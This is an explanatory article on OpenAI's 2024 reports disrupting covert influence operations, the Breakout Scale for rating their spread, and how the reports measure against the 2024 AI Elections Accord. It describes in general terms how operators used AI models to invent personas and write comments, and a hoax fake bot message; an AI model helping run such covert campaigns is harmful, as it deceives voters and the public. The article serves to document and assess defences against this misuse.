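# OpenAI's 2024 reports on disrupting election influence operations

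## What OpenAI pledged in Munich, and how influence operations are rated

In 2024 OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, published three reports on people who had used its models to run covert political campaigns online. *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* came out on 30 May and covered five operations from Russia, China, Iran and Israel. *Disrupting a covert Iranian influence operation* followed on 16 August, and *Influence and cyber operations* on 9 October.

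Some of these operations posted about elections, in a year when more than 40 countries were due to vote. Three and a half months before the first report, OpenAI had signed a pledge, the AI Elections Accord's *A Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections* (2024), or "the accord" for short. In a November 2024 update on its election work, OpenAI (2024) described finding and disrupting influence operations as "a central part of our global elections work in 2024" and cited all three reports. The reports are often compared with the accord for these reasons.

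### OpenAI's rules, and what it does when it finds an operation

OpenAI calls these campaigns "covert influence operations". In May it defined them as operations that "attempt to manipulate public opinion or influence political outcomes" and do so "without revealing the true identity or intentions of the actors behind them". Because the definition requires concealment, it excludes a government that argues its case under its own name, even if the argument is misleading. A network of invented Americans who post only accurate news would still qualify if someone abroad were using them to sway opinion. The operation need not succeed or concern an election.

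The company's usage policies covered both ChatGPT and the API, the interface through which software, rather than a person typing, sends requests to the models. In January 2024 OpenAI picked out three of the rules as relevant to elections:

- Users could not build applications for political campaigning or lobbying. OpenAI said it did not yet know how effective its tools might be for personalised persuasion.
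- They could not build chatbots that pose as real people or institutions, for example a candidate or a local government.
- They could not build applications that deter people from voting, whether by misstating when, where or who may vote or by telling them that a vote is meaningless.

The 2024 policies also barred disinformation, fake online engagement and impersonation, activities closer to the daily work of an influence operation. The changelog in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) shows a revision on 10 January 2024 and the next on 29 January 2025, so the same rules applied throughout the period of the three reports. The version in force since 20 November 2026 mentions "foreign or domestic election interference".

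When OpenAI finds an operation, it bans the accounts and shares threat indicators, which are technical traces, such as web domains and account names, that let another company find the same operation on its own service. In May, OpenAI shared these with "industry peers". In August, it also shared intelligence with government and campaign stakeholders, and published five of the operation's web domains in its report. Sharing matters because an AI company sees only part of an operation. OpenAI can watch someone draft a hundred comments, but it said in May that "we do not always know how content generated by our products is distributed". A social media company can see the posts and the accounts, but usually not the tool used to write them.

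The last step is to publish a threat report, the industry's term for a public account of the misuse a company found on its service, with case studies and the action it took. According to OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), the company has published such findings regularly since February 2024 and intends to continue.

### The accord

Technology companies announced the accord on 16 February 2024 at the Munich Security Conference, an annual gathering on international security. The main concern at the time was faked voices and faces. In *Tech giants sign voluntary accord to combat election deepfakes generated with AI*, O'Brien and Swenson (2024) described robocalls that had imitated President Biden a month earlier to discourage voting in New Hampshire's primary, and fake recordings of a candidate discussing plans to rig an election in Slovakia, released days before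 the vote.

Twenty companies initially signed the Munich Security Conference's *A Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections*. Adobe, Amazon, Google, IBM, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and TikTok announced it, and twelve others joined them, including X and the AI developer Anthropic. The accord now lists 27 signatories.

The signatories call the document "a voluntary framework of principles and actions". It sets no penalties or reporting deadlines and does not provide for an outside body to check compliance. Each company acts in line with its own policies. As O'Brien and Swenson noted, the companies did not commit to ban or remove deepfakes. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, told them that nobody was trying to "impose a straitjacket on everybody". The conference became the convener, a role it describes as coordinating and supporting the signatories and organising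 events, including a discussion in Rio de Janeiro in November 2024. The companies undertook to pursue the commitments "through 2024", a little over ten months.

The accord covers Deceptive AI Election Content, which it defines as "convincing AI-generated audio, video, and images" that meet either of two conditions. They either "deceptively fake or alter the appearance, voice, or actions" of candidates, election officials and "other key stakeholders" in a democratic election, or give voters false information about "when, where, and how they can lawfully vote". The definition omits written text, the main product of the operations that OpenAI later reported.

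The accord also covers only content that people create with a signatory's "publicly accessible, large-scale platforms or open foundational models", or distribute on its large social or publishing platforms. It exempts models or demos "intended for research purposes" and those meant for "primarily business-to-business (or 'enterprise') uses", on the grounds that they present different risks and different opportunities to reduce harm.

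Within those limits the signatories set themselves seven goals (prevention, provenance, detection, responsive protection, evaluation, public awareness and resilience) and made eight numbered commitments:

1. To develop and use technology that reduces the risk. Much of this concerns provenance, meaning information attached to a piece of media that shows where it came from, such as a watermark or signed metadata.
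2. To assess the models in scope "to understand the risks they may present regarding Deceptive AI Election Content". The purpose is to learn how people might abuse the models and to improve the controls against it.
3. To seek to detect the distribution of such content where it is "hosted on our online distribution platforms", is intended for the public and "could be mistaken as real".
4. To seek to "appropriately address" the content they detect on those platforms, consistently with free expression and safety. Publishing policies and labelling AI-generated media are the examples given, and platform operators are to take care over satire, art, documentary and political speech.
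5. To foster resilience across the industry. Signatories are to tell one another what works best and, when incidents occur, to look for ways ("exploring pathways") of passing on good tools or "technical signals" about such content.
6. To provide "transparency to the public regarding how we address Deceptive AI Election Content". A company might do this by publishing its policies, by giving updates on provenance research, or by "informing the public about other actions taken in line with these commitments".
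7. To keep engaging with civil society organisations, academics and other experts around the world.
8. To support public awareness and resilience, for instance through education campaigns and open-source tools.

Under the fifth commitment, a company promises to share best practices, but only to explore ways of sharing technical signals. The third and fourth apply only to the signatory's own distribution platforms, so they don't require an AI developer to do anything about posts on someone else's social network. The sixth includes unspecified "other actions" among its examples, but these must still be in line with the commitments, and commitments two to six all refer back to the defined term.

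Makanju (2024), OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, replied on 29 May to Senator Mark Warner, who had written to ask about the company's work under the accord. Her letter describes signed metadata on images from DALL·E 3, OpenAI's image generator, and a classifier, still in testing, to recognise those images. It also describes how ChatGPT refers voters' questions to official websites, a fund with Microsoft for training in AI literacy, and meetings with election officials and civil society. The letter does not mention influence operations, although OpenAI published its first report on them the next day.

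### The Breakout Scale

OpenAI rated how far each operation spread using the Breakout Scale, which the investigator Ben Nimmo published in 2020 through the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington. Nimmo argued that even the people who run an influence operation find its impact hard to measure, and that the researchers who expose it seldom have reliable information on what it was meant to achieve. He therefore proposed rating operations by how many platforms their content is on and how many communities it has reached, which anyone can observe from the moment it is posted.

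Nimmo explained the specific meanings of both words in an essay for the Carnegie Endowment collection by Jackson, Smith and colleagues (2022). A community is a group of like-minded people who get news or other content from a common source. Examples include a Facebook group, a cluster of Twitter users who follow one another, and the readers of a local newspaper. Platforms include social networks, traditional media and the public statements of celebrities. The table gives the six categories as the Brookings paper defines them, with examples from the later essay.

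| Category | How far the content has spread | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One community on one platform | Twitter bots that repost one another and that no other user reposts |
| 2 | One community across several platforms, or several communities on one platform | Secondary Infektion, a Russian operation that posted forgeries on more than 300 platforms and forums, usually without any response from real users |
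| 3 | Several communities across several social media platforms | Spamouflage, a pro-Chinese network, when influencers in several countries began to pick up its posts in late 2020 |
| 4 | Beyond social media, into the mainstream press | A 2017 *Los Angeles Times* article that embedded two tweets from Russian troll accounts |
| 5 | To the audience of a celebrity, candidate or other prominent person | Jeremy Corbyn, as leader of the British opposition, presenting leaked documents that Secondary Infektion had put online |
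| 6 | A policy response or other concrete action, or a call for violence | Pakistan's government summoning the Swiss ambassador over an event that an influence operation had staged |

In an invented example, forty fake accounts on X claim that a town has secretly closed half its polling stations. They repost one another, and their only real followers are committed supporters of one party, so the operation is in Category 1. It enters Category 2 when the operators copy the claim to a Facebook page and a Telegram channel read by the same sort of partisans. It enters Category 3 when a parents' group on Facebook, football fans on X and a neighbourhood chat on Telegram take up the claim, because these people have little in common with the original followers or with one another. It reaches Category 4 when a regional newspaper writes about "anger over closed polling stations" and quotes two of the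 fake accounts as local voters. The article counts even if it doesn't endorse the claim, because it spreads the claim to people who had not seen it before.

None of these steps depends directly on audience size. A partisan Facebook page with many thousands of followers stays in Category 1 if its posts spread only among people who already agree with them. EU DisinfoLab's *Decoding disinformation impact frameworks and indicators* (2025) compared six frameworks and found that the Breakout Scale's indicators cover platforms, communities, press coverage and public figures, but not views or engagement (shares and reactions). It also found that the scale, unlike most of the others, has specific indicators and thresholds that an investigator can apply.

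A rating also applies only to a particular time, so Nimmo advises treating a long campaign as a series of episodes, each with its own category. Secondary Infektion was in Category 2 for almost all of its campaign, then reached Category 5 when Corbyn held up its documents a few weeks before a general election. Spamouflage, one of the five operations in OpenAI's May report, was also usually in Category 2, but one of its videos reached Category 5 when Venezuela's foreign minister reposted it to 1.7 million followers. Nimmo therefore recommends keeping records on operations that appear to be failing.

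The scale measures potential impact, a phrase Nimmo says he chose deliberately. Measuring actual effects on a society would take much larger datasets and analysis after the event. The scale rests mainly on the reasoning that content cannot sway people who never see it, but may or may not sway those who do. This suits operations that are trying to go viral. It suits others less well, according to the 2026 paper *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations*, which cites an April 2025 case in which Anthropic called for additional frameworks to assess operations built on personal relationships and on joining communities.

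OpenAI's reports describe the scale more simply, saying that it "assesses the impact" of covert operations from 1 to 6. In May, OpenAI explained Category 2 as "activity on multiple platforms, but no breakout into authentic communities". This matches the first of Nimmo's two ways to qualify for the category. An operation on a single platform can qualify only in the second way, when several communities there see its content. None of the five operations in the May report rated higher than a 2. OpenAI placed the August operation at the "low end" of Category 2, and in October it assigned Category 2 to every election-related operation it had disrupted that year.

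## What the three reports disclosed, and OpenAI's case that few people were reached

Across the three reports, OpenAI described thirteen cases of covert influence or similar deception. It found none in which AI-written content had drawn a large audience, and it published follower counts, likes or replies for most of them. The table's third column follows OpenAI's October count of the networks that posted about elections, and a dash marks the cases OpenAI left out of that count.

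| Operation | Origin | Election content | Breakout Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad Grammar | Russia | – | 1 |
| Doppelganger | Russia | – | 2 |
| Spamouflage | China | – | 2 |
| IUVM | Iran | – | 2 |
| Zero Zeno | Israel | India, for less than a day | 2 |
| Storm-2035 | Iran | United States, among other topics | Low 2 |
| A2Z | United States | European Parliament, as a side topic | Top of 2 |
| Rwandan network | Rwanda | Rwanda, its only subject | "Potentially" 2 |
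| "Russian troll" hoax | Probably United States | – | Upper 3 |
| Stop News | Russia | – | 3 |
| Bet Bot | Not given | – | 2 |
| Corrupt Comment | Not given | – | 1 |
| Tort Report | Not given | – | 1 |

### The five operations in the May report

Bad Grammar was a previously unreported comment-spamming operation on the messaging app Telegram. According to OpenAI's *Bad Grammar* (2024), individuals from Russia had the models debug code for automatic posting and then write short replies to other people's posts. At least a dozen Telegram accounts published these replies. The operators also posted some of the models' refusals. In English, they posed as invented Americans of the left and the right, who sometimes disagreed under the same post, and often used the day's news to argue against supporting Ukraine. In Russian, they accused the presidents of Ukraine and Moldova of corruption. Very few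 of the comments got a like or a reply, and they usually made up a minority of the replies to a post, so they did not drown out other opinions.

Doppelganger, an older and better-known operation, imitates real news websites to undermine support for Ukraine, and the US Treasury has linked it to the Kremlin, as the Los Angeles public broadcaster LAist reported. OpenAI's *Operation "Doppelganger"* (2024) describes four clusters of accounts that worked like separate teams. One wrote comments in five languages for X and the meme-sharing site 9GAG. The others translated Russian articles into English and French, corrected French articles for a Doppelganger website, and turned German articles into Facebook posts.

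A typical 9GAG post got 5 to 10 upvotes, mostly from the operation's own accounts, and between 15 and 200 downvotes. One post, in a channel for motor vehicles, paired a comment about Ukraine with a video about Gaza, apparently by mistake, and got 11 upvotes and 93 downvotes. Real users noticed these posts, but often only to call the accounts bots. On X, a typical post had around 1,000 shares but no likes or replies, so OpenAI suspected the shares were fake. The operators also asked for cartoons of prominent European politicians and critics of Russia, which the models refused to draw.

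Meta has attributed Spamouflage to people associated with Chinese law enforcement, and the FBI has attributed some of its posts to a unit of China's Ministry of Public Security. Its operators used the models partly for office work, such as summarising posts by critics of the Chinese government. They also used them to debug code for revealscum.com, a website that published personal details of critics in the Chinese diaspora and called them traitors, and to write articles accusing Japan of polluting the Pacific with water from the Fukushima nuclear plant. In April 2024 the operation attacked the dissident Cai Xia on X with a post and ten replies, all from accounts that used the operation's text. OpenAI's *Operation "Spamouflage"* (2024) records that some of the network's posts were viewed only by OpenAI's investigators.

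The International Union of Virtual Media (IUVM) is an Iranian organisation that publishes articles against the United States and Israel. It used OpenAI's models to write and proofread these articles in English and French, and to produce headlines and website tags. The tags on one article included a reply from the model. OpenAI's *IUVM* (2024) reports that the organisation had 10 followers on TikTok, 76 on the Russian social network VKontakte and 274 on another, Odnoklassniki. These figures show that AI-written articles had not rebuilt IUVM's audience, but they are weak evidence about AI, because social media companies had repeatedly removed its accounts and the FBI had seized its earlier web domains in 2020.

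Zero Zeno was a commercial operation run by STOIC, an Israeli firm that manages political campaigns. It operated on Facebook, Instagram, X, YouTube and four websites that posed as activist groups. STOIC's staff used OpenAI's models to write articles and comments and to invent people of a given age, gender and location. Separate campaigns attacked the UN's relief agency for Palestinians, pro-Palestinian protesters at American universities and Qatar's investments in the United States. Another praised the Histadrut, Israel's trade union federation.

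In May 2024 STOIC also began targeting India, which was in the middle of a general election, with comments that criticised the ruling BJP and praised the opposition Congress party. OpenAI stopped this less than 24 hours after it began, so the comments had little time to attract engagement. STOIC also seemed to be preparing a campaign for Ghana. OpenAI's *Operation "Zero Zeno"* (2024) reports little if any engagement except from the operation's own accounts, and a YouTube channel whose only video had no views. It adds that Meta and X had already disabled many of the accounts, so the engagement figures may be incomplete.

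### Storm-2035 and the US presidential election

The August report concerned a single operation, which Microsoft had exposed a week earlier. On 9 August, Microsoft's *Iran steps into US election 2024 with cyber-enabled influence operations* (2024) named an Iranian network of four websites that posed as American news outlets. They were part of a campaign that had run more than a dozen sites in English, French, Spanish and Arabic since at least 2020. Nio Thinker insulted Donald Trump for liberal readers, and Savannah Time claimed to be a conservative source of local news in Savannah. A third site, EvenPolitics, was still publishing about ten articles a week, although X had removed a network of fake accounts that promoted it in 2022. Microsoft found signs that the sites used AI to reword articles stolen from American publications. It had seen little promotion of them on social media, but thought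 this might begin closer to election day.

Using Microsoft's information, OpenAI found and banned a cluster of ChatGPT accounts. The operators had used them to produce articles in English, typically 700 to 900 words long, and short comments in English and Spanish. The articles appeared on five websites posing as progressive or conservative news outlets, and the comments appeared on a dozen X accounts and one Instagram account. The operators produced some of the comments by asking ChatGPT to rewrite what other people had posted.

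The X accounts also took both sides. One criticised Kamala Harris under the hashtag #DumpKamala, and another warned against Trump under #DumpTrump. The election was only one of the operation's main topics, along with the war in Gaza and Israel's presence at the Olympic Games. The operation also wrote, less often, about Venezuelan politics, the rights of Latino communities in the United States and Scottish independence. It mixed in posts about fashion and beauty, perhaps to make the accounts look real or to build a following.

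Most of the posts that OpenAI identified received few or no likes, shares or comments, and it found no sign that anyone shared the articles on social media. OpenAI therefore put the operation at the low end of Category 2. Microsoft had independently examined several of the same websites and found much the same, which makes this one of the better-supported findings in the three reports.

The operators still wanted to claim success. According to OpenAI's October account of the case, one of them asked ChatGPT for an article arguing that Microsoft's exposure of the operation proved that Iranian cyber operations had more impact than Russian or Chinese ones. OpenAI did not find the article online.

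After OpenAI shared its findings, Meta disabled the Instagram account, which posed as a supporter of Scottish independence, and linked it to a 2021 Iranian campaign aimed at people in Scotland, as Axios' *OpenAI deactivates ChatGPT accounts linked to Iranian disinformation operation* (2024) reported. (OpenAI's October report gives the year as 2021 in one place and the date as December 2022 in another.) Nobody had publicly connected the two operations before. Microsoft had identified the websites and Meta knew about the older campaign, but OpenAI could see that the same people were writing for both the websites and the social media accounts.

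### What "more than 20" meant in October

OpenAI's October report, *An update on disrupting deceptive uses of AI* (2024), opened with a much larger number, stating that the company had disrupted "more than 20 operations and deceptive networks" since the start of the year. The preceding sentence mentioned "this year of global elections", so a reader could easily take the number for a count of attempts to interfere in elections.

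Most of them were nothing of the kind. The total covers hacking, influence operations and other deceptive activity, and it includes cases from earlier reports. The October report itself has eleven case studies, one of them Storm-2035 again. Three are about hackers:

- SweetSpecter, a suspected Chinese group that sent malicious emails to OpenAI's own employees.
- CyberAv3ngers, a group with reported ties to Iran's Revolutionary Guards, which researched the controllers that run water and energy systems.
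- STORM-0817, an Iranian group that was developing malware for Android phones.

The other eight are listed as covert influence operations, although not all fit OpenAI's definition of the term. Bet Bot used sports chatter on X, with an occasional political comment, to disguise accounts that sent people links to gambling sites. OpenAI described it as a modern spam network, not an attempt to influence politics. Tort Report produced complaints that users could file with Facebook and YouTube against independent Vietnamese media, but none of the posts in question had been removed. Corrupt Comment was political but tiny, and attacked the foundation of the late Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny from X accounts that mostly had no followers.

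OpenAI counted only four networks that posted anything about elections that year: Zero Zeno, Storm-2035, A2Z and the Rwandan network. Only the Rwandan network dealt exclusively with an election. The count leaves out some political operations, such as Bad Grammar, which wrote about American politics, and Doppelganger, which wrote about European politics.

### A2Z

A2Z is the most informative of the election cases because it relied most heavily on AI. OpenAI traced the operation to the United States, but its content mainly praised the government of Azerbaijan and defended that government's human rights record. Because its other subjects ranged from cryptocurrency to investing in the United Arab Emirates, OpenAI thought it might be a commercial operation.

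The operators connected to OpenAI's models through the API. The models wrote biographies for invented people, analysed posts and comments by real ones, drafted replies in many languages and proofread them. The operators posted the replies on X and Facebook. Some were about the European Parliament elections in France or politics in Italy, Poland, Germany and the United States. The invented people's politics varied by country. An X account aimed at Americans posed as a liberal and criticised Trump, while French-language Facebook accounts criticised President Macron and supported the far-right National Rally.

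OpenAI looked at about 150 accounts and thought there were probably hundreds in total. The most popular one it found on X had 222 followers, while accounts there typically had between about 15 and the low twenties. The most successful Facebook post got 36 reactions, while posts usually got 0 to 5. Some accounts had paid for X's blue checkmark, with no obvious benefit.

But real people sometimes replied. In one Turkish thread, an A2Z account exchanged several messages with two users about the legacy of Atatürk, the founder of modern Turkey. Other people contradicted the fake accounts. Because of these exchanges, OpenAI placed A2Z at the top of Category 2, "with a risk of breaking out into Category Three".

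OpenAI cut off the operation in early June, shortly before the European Parliament elections. The social media accounts it had identified then posted nothing during the election periods in the EU, France and the United Kingdom. Some resumed in late August. A few of their new posts looked AI-generated, but the text had not come from OpenAI's models.

### The two cases that spread furthest

OpenAI gave only two cases a rating of 3. One was Stop News, a Russian operation that looked like the work of a marketing company. It ran websites posing as news outlets in Britain and Africa and illustrated many of its articles and tweets with DALL·E images, often in a bright cartoon style. OpenAI saw no sign that the operation meant to pass these images off as pictures of real events. Much of the English text covered ordinary British news, sport and culture, and one website mixed this with criticism of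 Britain's support for Ukraine.

Stop News did as badly on social media as the other operations. Most of its X accounts had fewer than a hundred followers, and Meta counted 2,100 followers across Facebook and Instagram. The higher rating came mainly from "information partnerships" with real organisations, among them a Welsh school, a Yorkshire church and a Californian association of chambers of commerce. The organisations announced the partnerships on their own websites. OpenAI did not know how the operators had arranged the partnerships or whether the partners heard much from them afterwards.

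This case fits OpenAI's general argument less well than the others. The partnerships did not depend on any post going viral. The operation used the models to write articles for its websites, and a website full of fluent local news is easier to mistake for a real outlet. The articles may therefore have helped it gain trust in a way that likes and shares do not measure.

The other case was a hoax. On 18 June 2024 an X account posted what looked like an error message from ChatGPT, as if a Russian bot had exposed itself by accident. The message contained an instruction in Russian to argue for Trump in English, and a notice that the user had run out of credits. OpenAI concluded that its models could not have produced the message, because the code was invalid and the model name was wrong. It was apparently written by hand. The person behind the account was probably in the United States and had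 earlier used the models to start arguments on X, on subjects from motorcycles to whether the Earth is flat.

A screenshot shows the original hoax post with five reposts, 14 quotes and three likes. Posts about it spread at least a thousand times further, and journalists sent inquiries. OpenAI rated the hoax at the upper end of Category 3 and noted that no actual use of AI in the October case studies had spread as far.

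OpenAI's list of election-related networks includes neither Stop News nor the hoax, which is why the company could place every network on the list in Category 2. Excluding Stop News seems fair, but excluding the hoax is more debatable because it showed a supposed Russian bot campaigning for Trump less than five months before Americans voted.

### More output, but no larger audience

OpenAI's full May report, *AI and Covert Influence Operations* (2024), distinguishes "between effort and effect". Ben Nimmo, the inventor of the Breakout Scale, wrote it after joining OpenAI. He accepted that AI helped the operators produce more text with fewer language errors and save time on chores such as translation. A2Z was a later and stronger example of this help, since an operation of its size would once have needed a large team of paid commenters, which is expensive and risks leaks. But there was no sign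 that the extra text brought in more real readers.

This argument does not require knowing how the same operations would have done without AI. If a post gets three likes, AI cannot have added more than three. Near-zero engagement therefore means the models can have added very little, at least for the posts OpenAI found and the reactions it could count. Engagement was also this low across operations that had little else in common, from Telegram spam in Russian to long articles in English for American voters.

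OpenAI argues that the operators lacked readers rather than text. A comment has to reach people and then compete with everything real people post. For example, many Spamouflage accounts published more manual content than AI content, before and after they began using the models, and neither kind found an audience. The two cases rated 3 also support this explanation, since one spread because real users enjoyed the joke and the other relied on local organisations.

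Other companies reported similar findings in 2024. Microsoft said that nearly all the actors it followed had tried AI content, but many had gone back to simple edits, misleading descriptions of real material and false claims bearing trusted logos. The Russian group it considered most impactful as of late June specialised in videos with fake journalists and invented whistleblowers. According to the San Francisco broadcaster KQED, Meta found in May that AI had not affected its ability to disrupt influence operations, though that finding does not measure the operations' reach or influence.

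In October, Nimmo told reporters that the operators were still experimenting and had made no breakthrough in building audiences, according to Axios' *OpenAI report details election interference efforts, hoaxes* (2024). But OpenAI had warned in May that any of these operations might reach a higher category if journalists, influencers or politicians unwittingly repeated their claims. In June 2026, OpenAI still found "no evidence of meaningful breakout" by a Chinese operation that posted about American data centres.

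Finally, OpenAI argues that relying on AI makes an operation easier to disrupt. A2Z used the models for its fake personas, research and replies, so a single ban disrupted all three. Spamouflage wrote most of its posts by other means, so it had much less to lose from a ban. A2Z's accounts stopped posting for weeks, which supports the argument, but the ban may not have been the only cause, because OpenAI also shared information about the operation with other companies.

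The advantage may also be temporary, since operators can switch to another supplier. By late August, some of A2Z's accounts were apparently posting text from a different model. When Stop News reappeared, OpenAI's *Operation "Stop News"* (2025) described the operation's efforts to make videos with other companies' AI tools.

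## Whether the reports fulfil the accord

OpenAI has presented its work against influence operations as progress under the accord. The accord's wording partly supports this, but most of what the operations produced falls outside the accord's definition of the content it covers.

### OpenAI's claim

In September 2024, signatories submitted statements to the accord's website on what they had done since February. In its entry in the AI Elections Accord's *Progress Update*, OpenAI reported that it had disrupted several covert influence operations, shared threat intelligence with government, civil society and industry, and published its findings. It did not link these actions to any numbered commitment. Meta also cited its public reporting on how such operations use AI, so OpenAI was not the only company to count such reporting as work under the accord.

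OpenAI repeated the claim in January 2025, in reply to the Brennan Center for Justice, a left-leaning policy institute at New York University. Park (2025), OpenAI's head of policy for the United States and Canada, included the disruptions in the part of the reply about the accord. Park also listed two of the company's threat reports, from February and August 2024, under an older pledge, the voluntary commitments that AI companies made to the White House in 2023. Park noted that "several of these efforts extend beyond the specific scope of the commitments" but did not say which.

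### Testing the claim against the text

The reports best fit the sixth commitment, on transparency. Its examples include telling the public about unspecified "other actions", and the reports describe whom OpenAI banned and why. They also fit the fifth, on resilience across the industry, if "technical signals" includes threat indicators. On this commitment, OpenAI did more than the accord asked, because it shared what it found.

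The preamble to the AI Elections Accord also supports OpenAI's case, because in it the signatories acknowledge that Deceptive AI Election Content "is not alone in posing these risks" and that they must keep investing to counter other threats to elections. But this acknowledgement is not one of the accord's eight commitments, and the fifth and sixth commitments both concern Deceptive AI Election Content as the accord defines it.

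That definition is the main difficulty, because it covers audio, video and images but not text. Writing for the Brennan Center in early 2024, Larry Norden and David Evan Harris objected that the accord had no plans for AI-generated text, although chatbots had already helped people spread election misinformation. Governing's *Big Tech's New Rules of the Road for AI and Elections* pointed out the same gap. These critics wanted a broader accord, but their reading of the existing one is hard to dispute. Under that reading, a comment about Trump posted on X by a fake American falls outside the accord's definition of Deceptive AI Election Content, even though it is deceptive.

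The images in the reports don't change this assessment much. Stop News's DALL·E images were often cartoons, and the models refused Doppelganger's requests for cartoons of politicians. Neither case involved a convincing fake of a candidate or false instructions about how to vote.

The third and fourth commitments fit the reports even less well, because the operations did not post on any distribution platform that OpenAI runs. OpenAI's closest equivalent was its GPT store, which offers customised versions of ChatGPT. Makanju told Senator Warner in May 2024 that users could report violations there.

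OpenAI would probably have investigated election influence operations without the accord. In January 2024, it had already listed "scaled influence operations" among the election abuses it was working to prevent. It also published its first threat report, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024), on 14 February, two days before the signing, though that report was about hacking rather than elections. SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft, OpenAI release new research on state-backed hackers’ use of AI models* (2024) confirms the publication date.

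OpenAI may still have kept its promise, because a company can keep a pledge by doing what it already intended to do, and the signatories expressly undertook to build on existing efforts. But the reports are poor evidence that the accord had an effect, since OpenAI might have published them anyway.

The reports count towards the transparency commitment on a generous reading, and towards the industry resilience commitment on a slightly more generous one. On a strict reading they count towards neither, because they contain almost nothing about the content that the signatories promised to address.

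The reports come closer to what the accord's critics wanted. Norden and Harris asked each company to report monthly, including on any AI systems that state actors or "digital mercenaries" with a history of election interference had used. OpenAI's reports on Iranian operators and on STOIC, the Israeli campaign firm, largely fit this request, but the company published only four threat reports in 2024, including the February one on hackers.

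The reports also partly address a complaint from Warner. After reading the companies' replies, he criticised "a very concerning lack of specificity and resourcing on enforcement", according to the Office of Sen. Mark Warner's *Chairman Warner Shares Responses from AI Companies on Efforts to Crack Down* (2024). OpenAI's case studies are specific about enforcement, but they do less to address his other main concern, that the industry had no robust, standard way to share information. OpenAI shared its findings case by case.

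### Measures that fit the definition better

OpenAI's work on images and audio was stronger evidence of compliance, because signatories promised this kind of work in the first commitment. By September 2024 OpenAI was adding signed metadata to every image created or edited with DALL·E 3, in ChatGPT and through the API. It had also built watermarks into Voice Engine, an unreleased model that imitates voices, and had given outside researchers a tool for recognising DALL·E 3 images.

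Norden and Harris called the standard behind the metadata "trivially easy to remove in seconds", and Park acknowledged that people can remove the metadata, though they cannot easily fake it.

ChatGPT also refused to create images of real people. OpenAI estimated that in the month before the US election, ChatGPT rejected more than 250,000 requests for DALL·E images of Trump, Harris, Vance, Biden and Walz. This is the most relevant figure OpenAI published on the accord's central concern, fake depictions of candidates. But many of the requests may have been jokes, and OpenAI didn't report how many requests got past the safeguard.

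When OpenAI released its video generator in December 2024, Warner welcomed new tools for detecting prohibited videos and reporting impersonation (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, *Statement of Sen. Mark R. Warner On Open AI’s Efforts*, 2024). The tools also fit the definition, but they came a month after the US election.

### The Brennan Center's scores

The Brennan Center counted the threat reports in OpenAI's favour. Its *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (13 February 2025) rated all 27 signatories on the eight commitments. It used companies' responses to Warner's request in May 2024, their September statements for the accord's website, and their responses to a request the Center sent in December. OpenAI was one of six companies that provided all three.

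The researchers used a company's best rating on each commitment as its composite score. OpenAI's composite score was "met" on all eight commitments, although no single response was rated "met" on all of them.

| Commitment | Reply to Warner | September statement | Reply to the Brennan Center |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Technology to reduce risk | Met | Met | Met |
| 2. Assessing models | Not met | Not met | Met |
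| 3. Detecting distribution | Partially met | Partially met | Met |
| 4. Addressing content | Met | Met | Partially met |
| 5. Industry resilience | Met | Partially met | Met |
| 6. Transparency | Partially met | Met | Met |
| 7. Engaging with experts | Met | Met | Met |
| 8. Public awareness | Met | Met | Met |

The Brennan Center's method appendix, *How Tech Companies Performed on Their Promises to Protect Elections from AI* (2025), explains the ratings. A company "met" a commitment if it described ample specific actions covering the commitment's full breadth, which usually meant most of the examples in the accord. Vaguer or narrower claims were rated "partially met". "Not met" included cases where a company provided no information. The Brennan Center assumed good faith and did not check the claims against outside evidence. It was more lenient where the accord only offers examples, as the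 transparency commitment does with "for instance".

The threat reports most directly affected OpenAI's transparency score. The Brennan Center rated OpenAI's reply to Warner "partially met" because the reply gave no details about removals of deceptive election content or how OpenAI was addressing such content. The Center rated the September statement "met", and the only evidence it listed was the published disruptions and the shared threat intelligence. The researchers did not discuss whether operations that mostly wrote text fell within the accord's definition. They credited the shared intelligence under transparency and engagement with experts, but not under industry resilience, the commitment that mentions technical signals.

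Two of the other scores look generous. OpenAI got "not met" twice on assessing models because it had not addressed the subject. It then got "met" for describing its outside testers, its published evaluations and its safety reports on new models. But Park had listed this testing under the White House commitments, and the risks named there included cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats and broader harms to society, but not faked candidates. When Meta cited "extensive red-teaming" (attempts to make a model misbehave to find its weaknesses), the Center rated Meta only "partially met" because it gave no examples involving deceptive election content. By that standard, OpenAI should probably have got the same rating.

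OpenAI's rating for detecting distribution rose to "met" because it automatically refuses prohibited requests and has a procedure for disclosing sensitive vulnerabilities. Neither measure detects content on a distribution platform. The Center also had a "not applicable" rating for commitments that a company's products did not allow it to fulfil, which might have suited OpenAI better.

The scores also depend heavily on what each company chose to mention. Microsoft exposed Storm-2035 a week before OpenAI reported on it, yet the researchers rated Microsoft's transparency composite only "partially met", in part because the company had not mentioned any published reports on deceptive election content. OpenAI's perfect composite is therefore better evidence that it described its work thoroughly than that the work was effective.

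The Center wrote that outsiders often could not verify the companies' progress because the accord gave independent groups no opportunity to audit it. The signatories had no duty to report, and because they had not agreed on common metrics, the information they provided varied widely. Across the three opportunities to report, companies addressed an average of 66.4 percent of the commitments, and fewer than half of the companies sent a statement to the accord's website or answered the Center. The Center recommended that signatories of future accords pay into a common fund for independent audits and that outside experts supervise the auditors.

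### After the accord's term ended

The signatories committed to the accord's steps only "through 2024", and there is no sign that they renewed it. In February 2025, Just Security's *The Munich Security Conference Provides an Opportunity to Improve* called for a longer-term approach with firmer promises on transparency. It recommended the Santa Clara Principles, standards for social media companies that include publishing figures on enforcement and on the accuracy of automated decisions.

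More than a year later, politicians and campaigners were still asking for new commitments. In a letter of 16 March, Senator Warner (2026) asked technology companies to commit publicly to a new list of measures. Warner described the accord and similar voluntary efforts as "some of the only meaningful interventions" against manipulated media before the US midterm elections. In June, Verified Voting's *Open Letter re AI Elections* (2026) called on companies to commit to the accord for future elections, which suggests that they had not already extended it.

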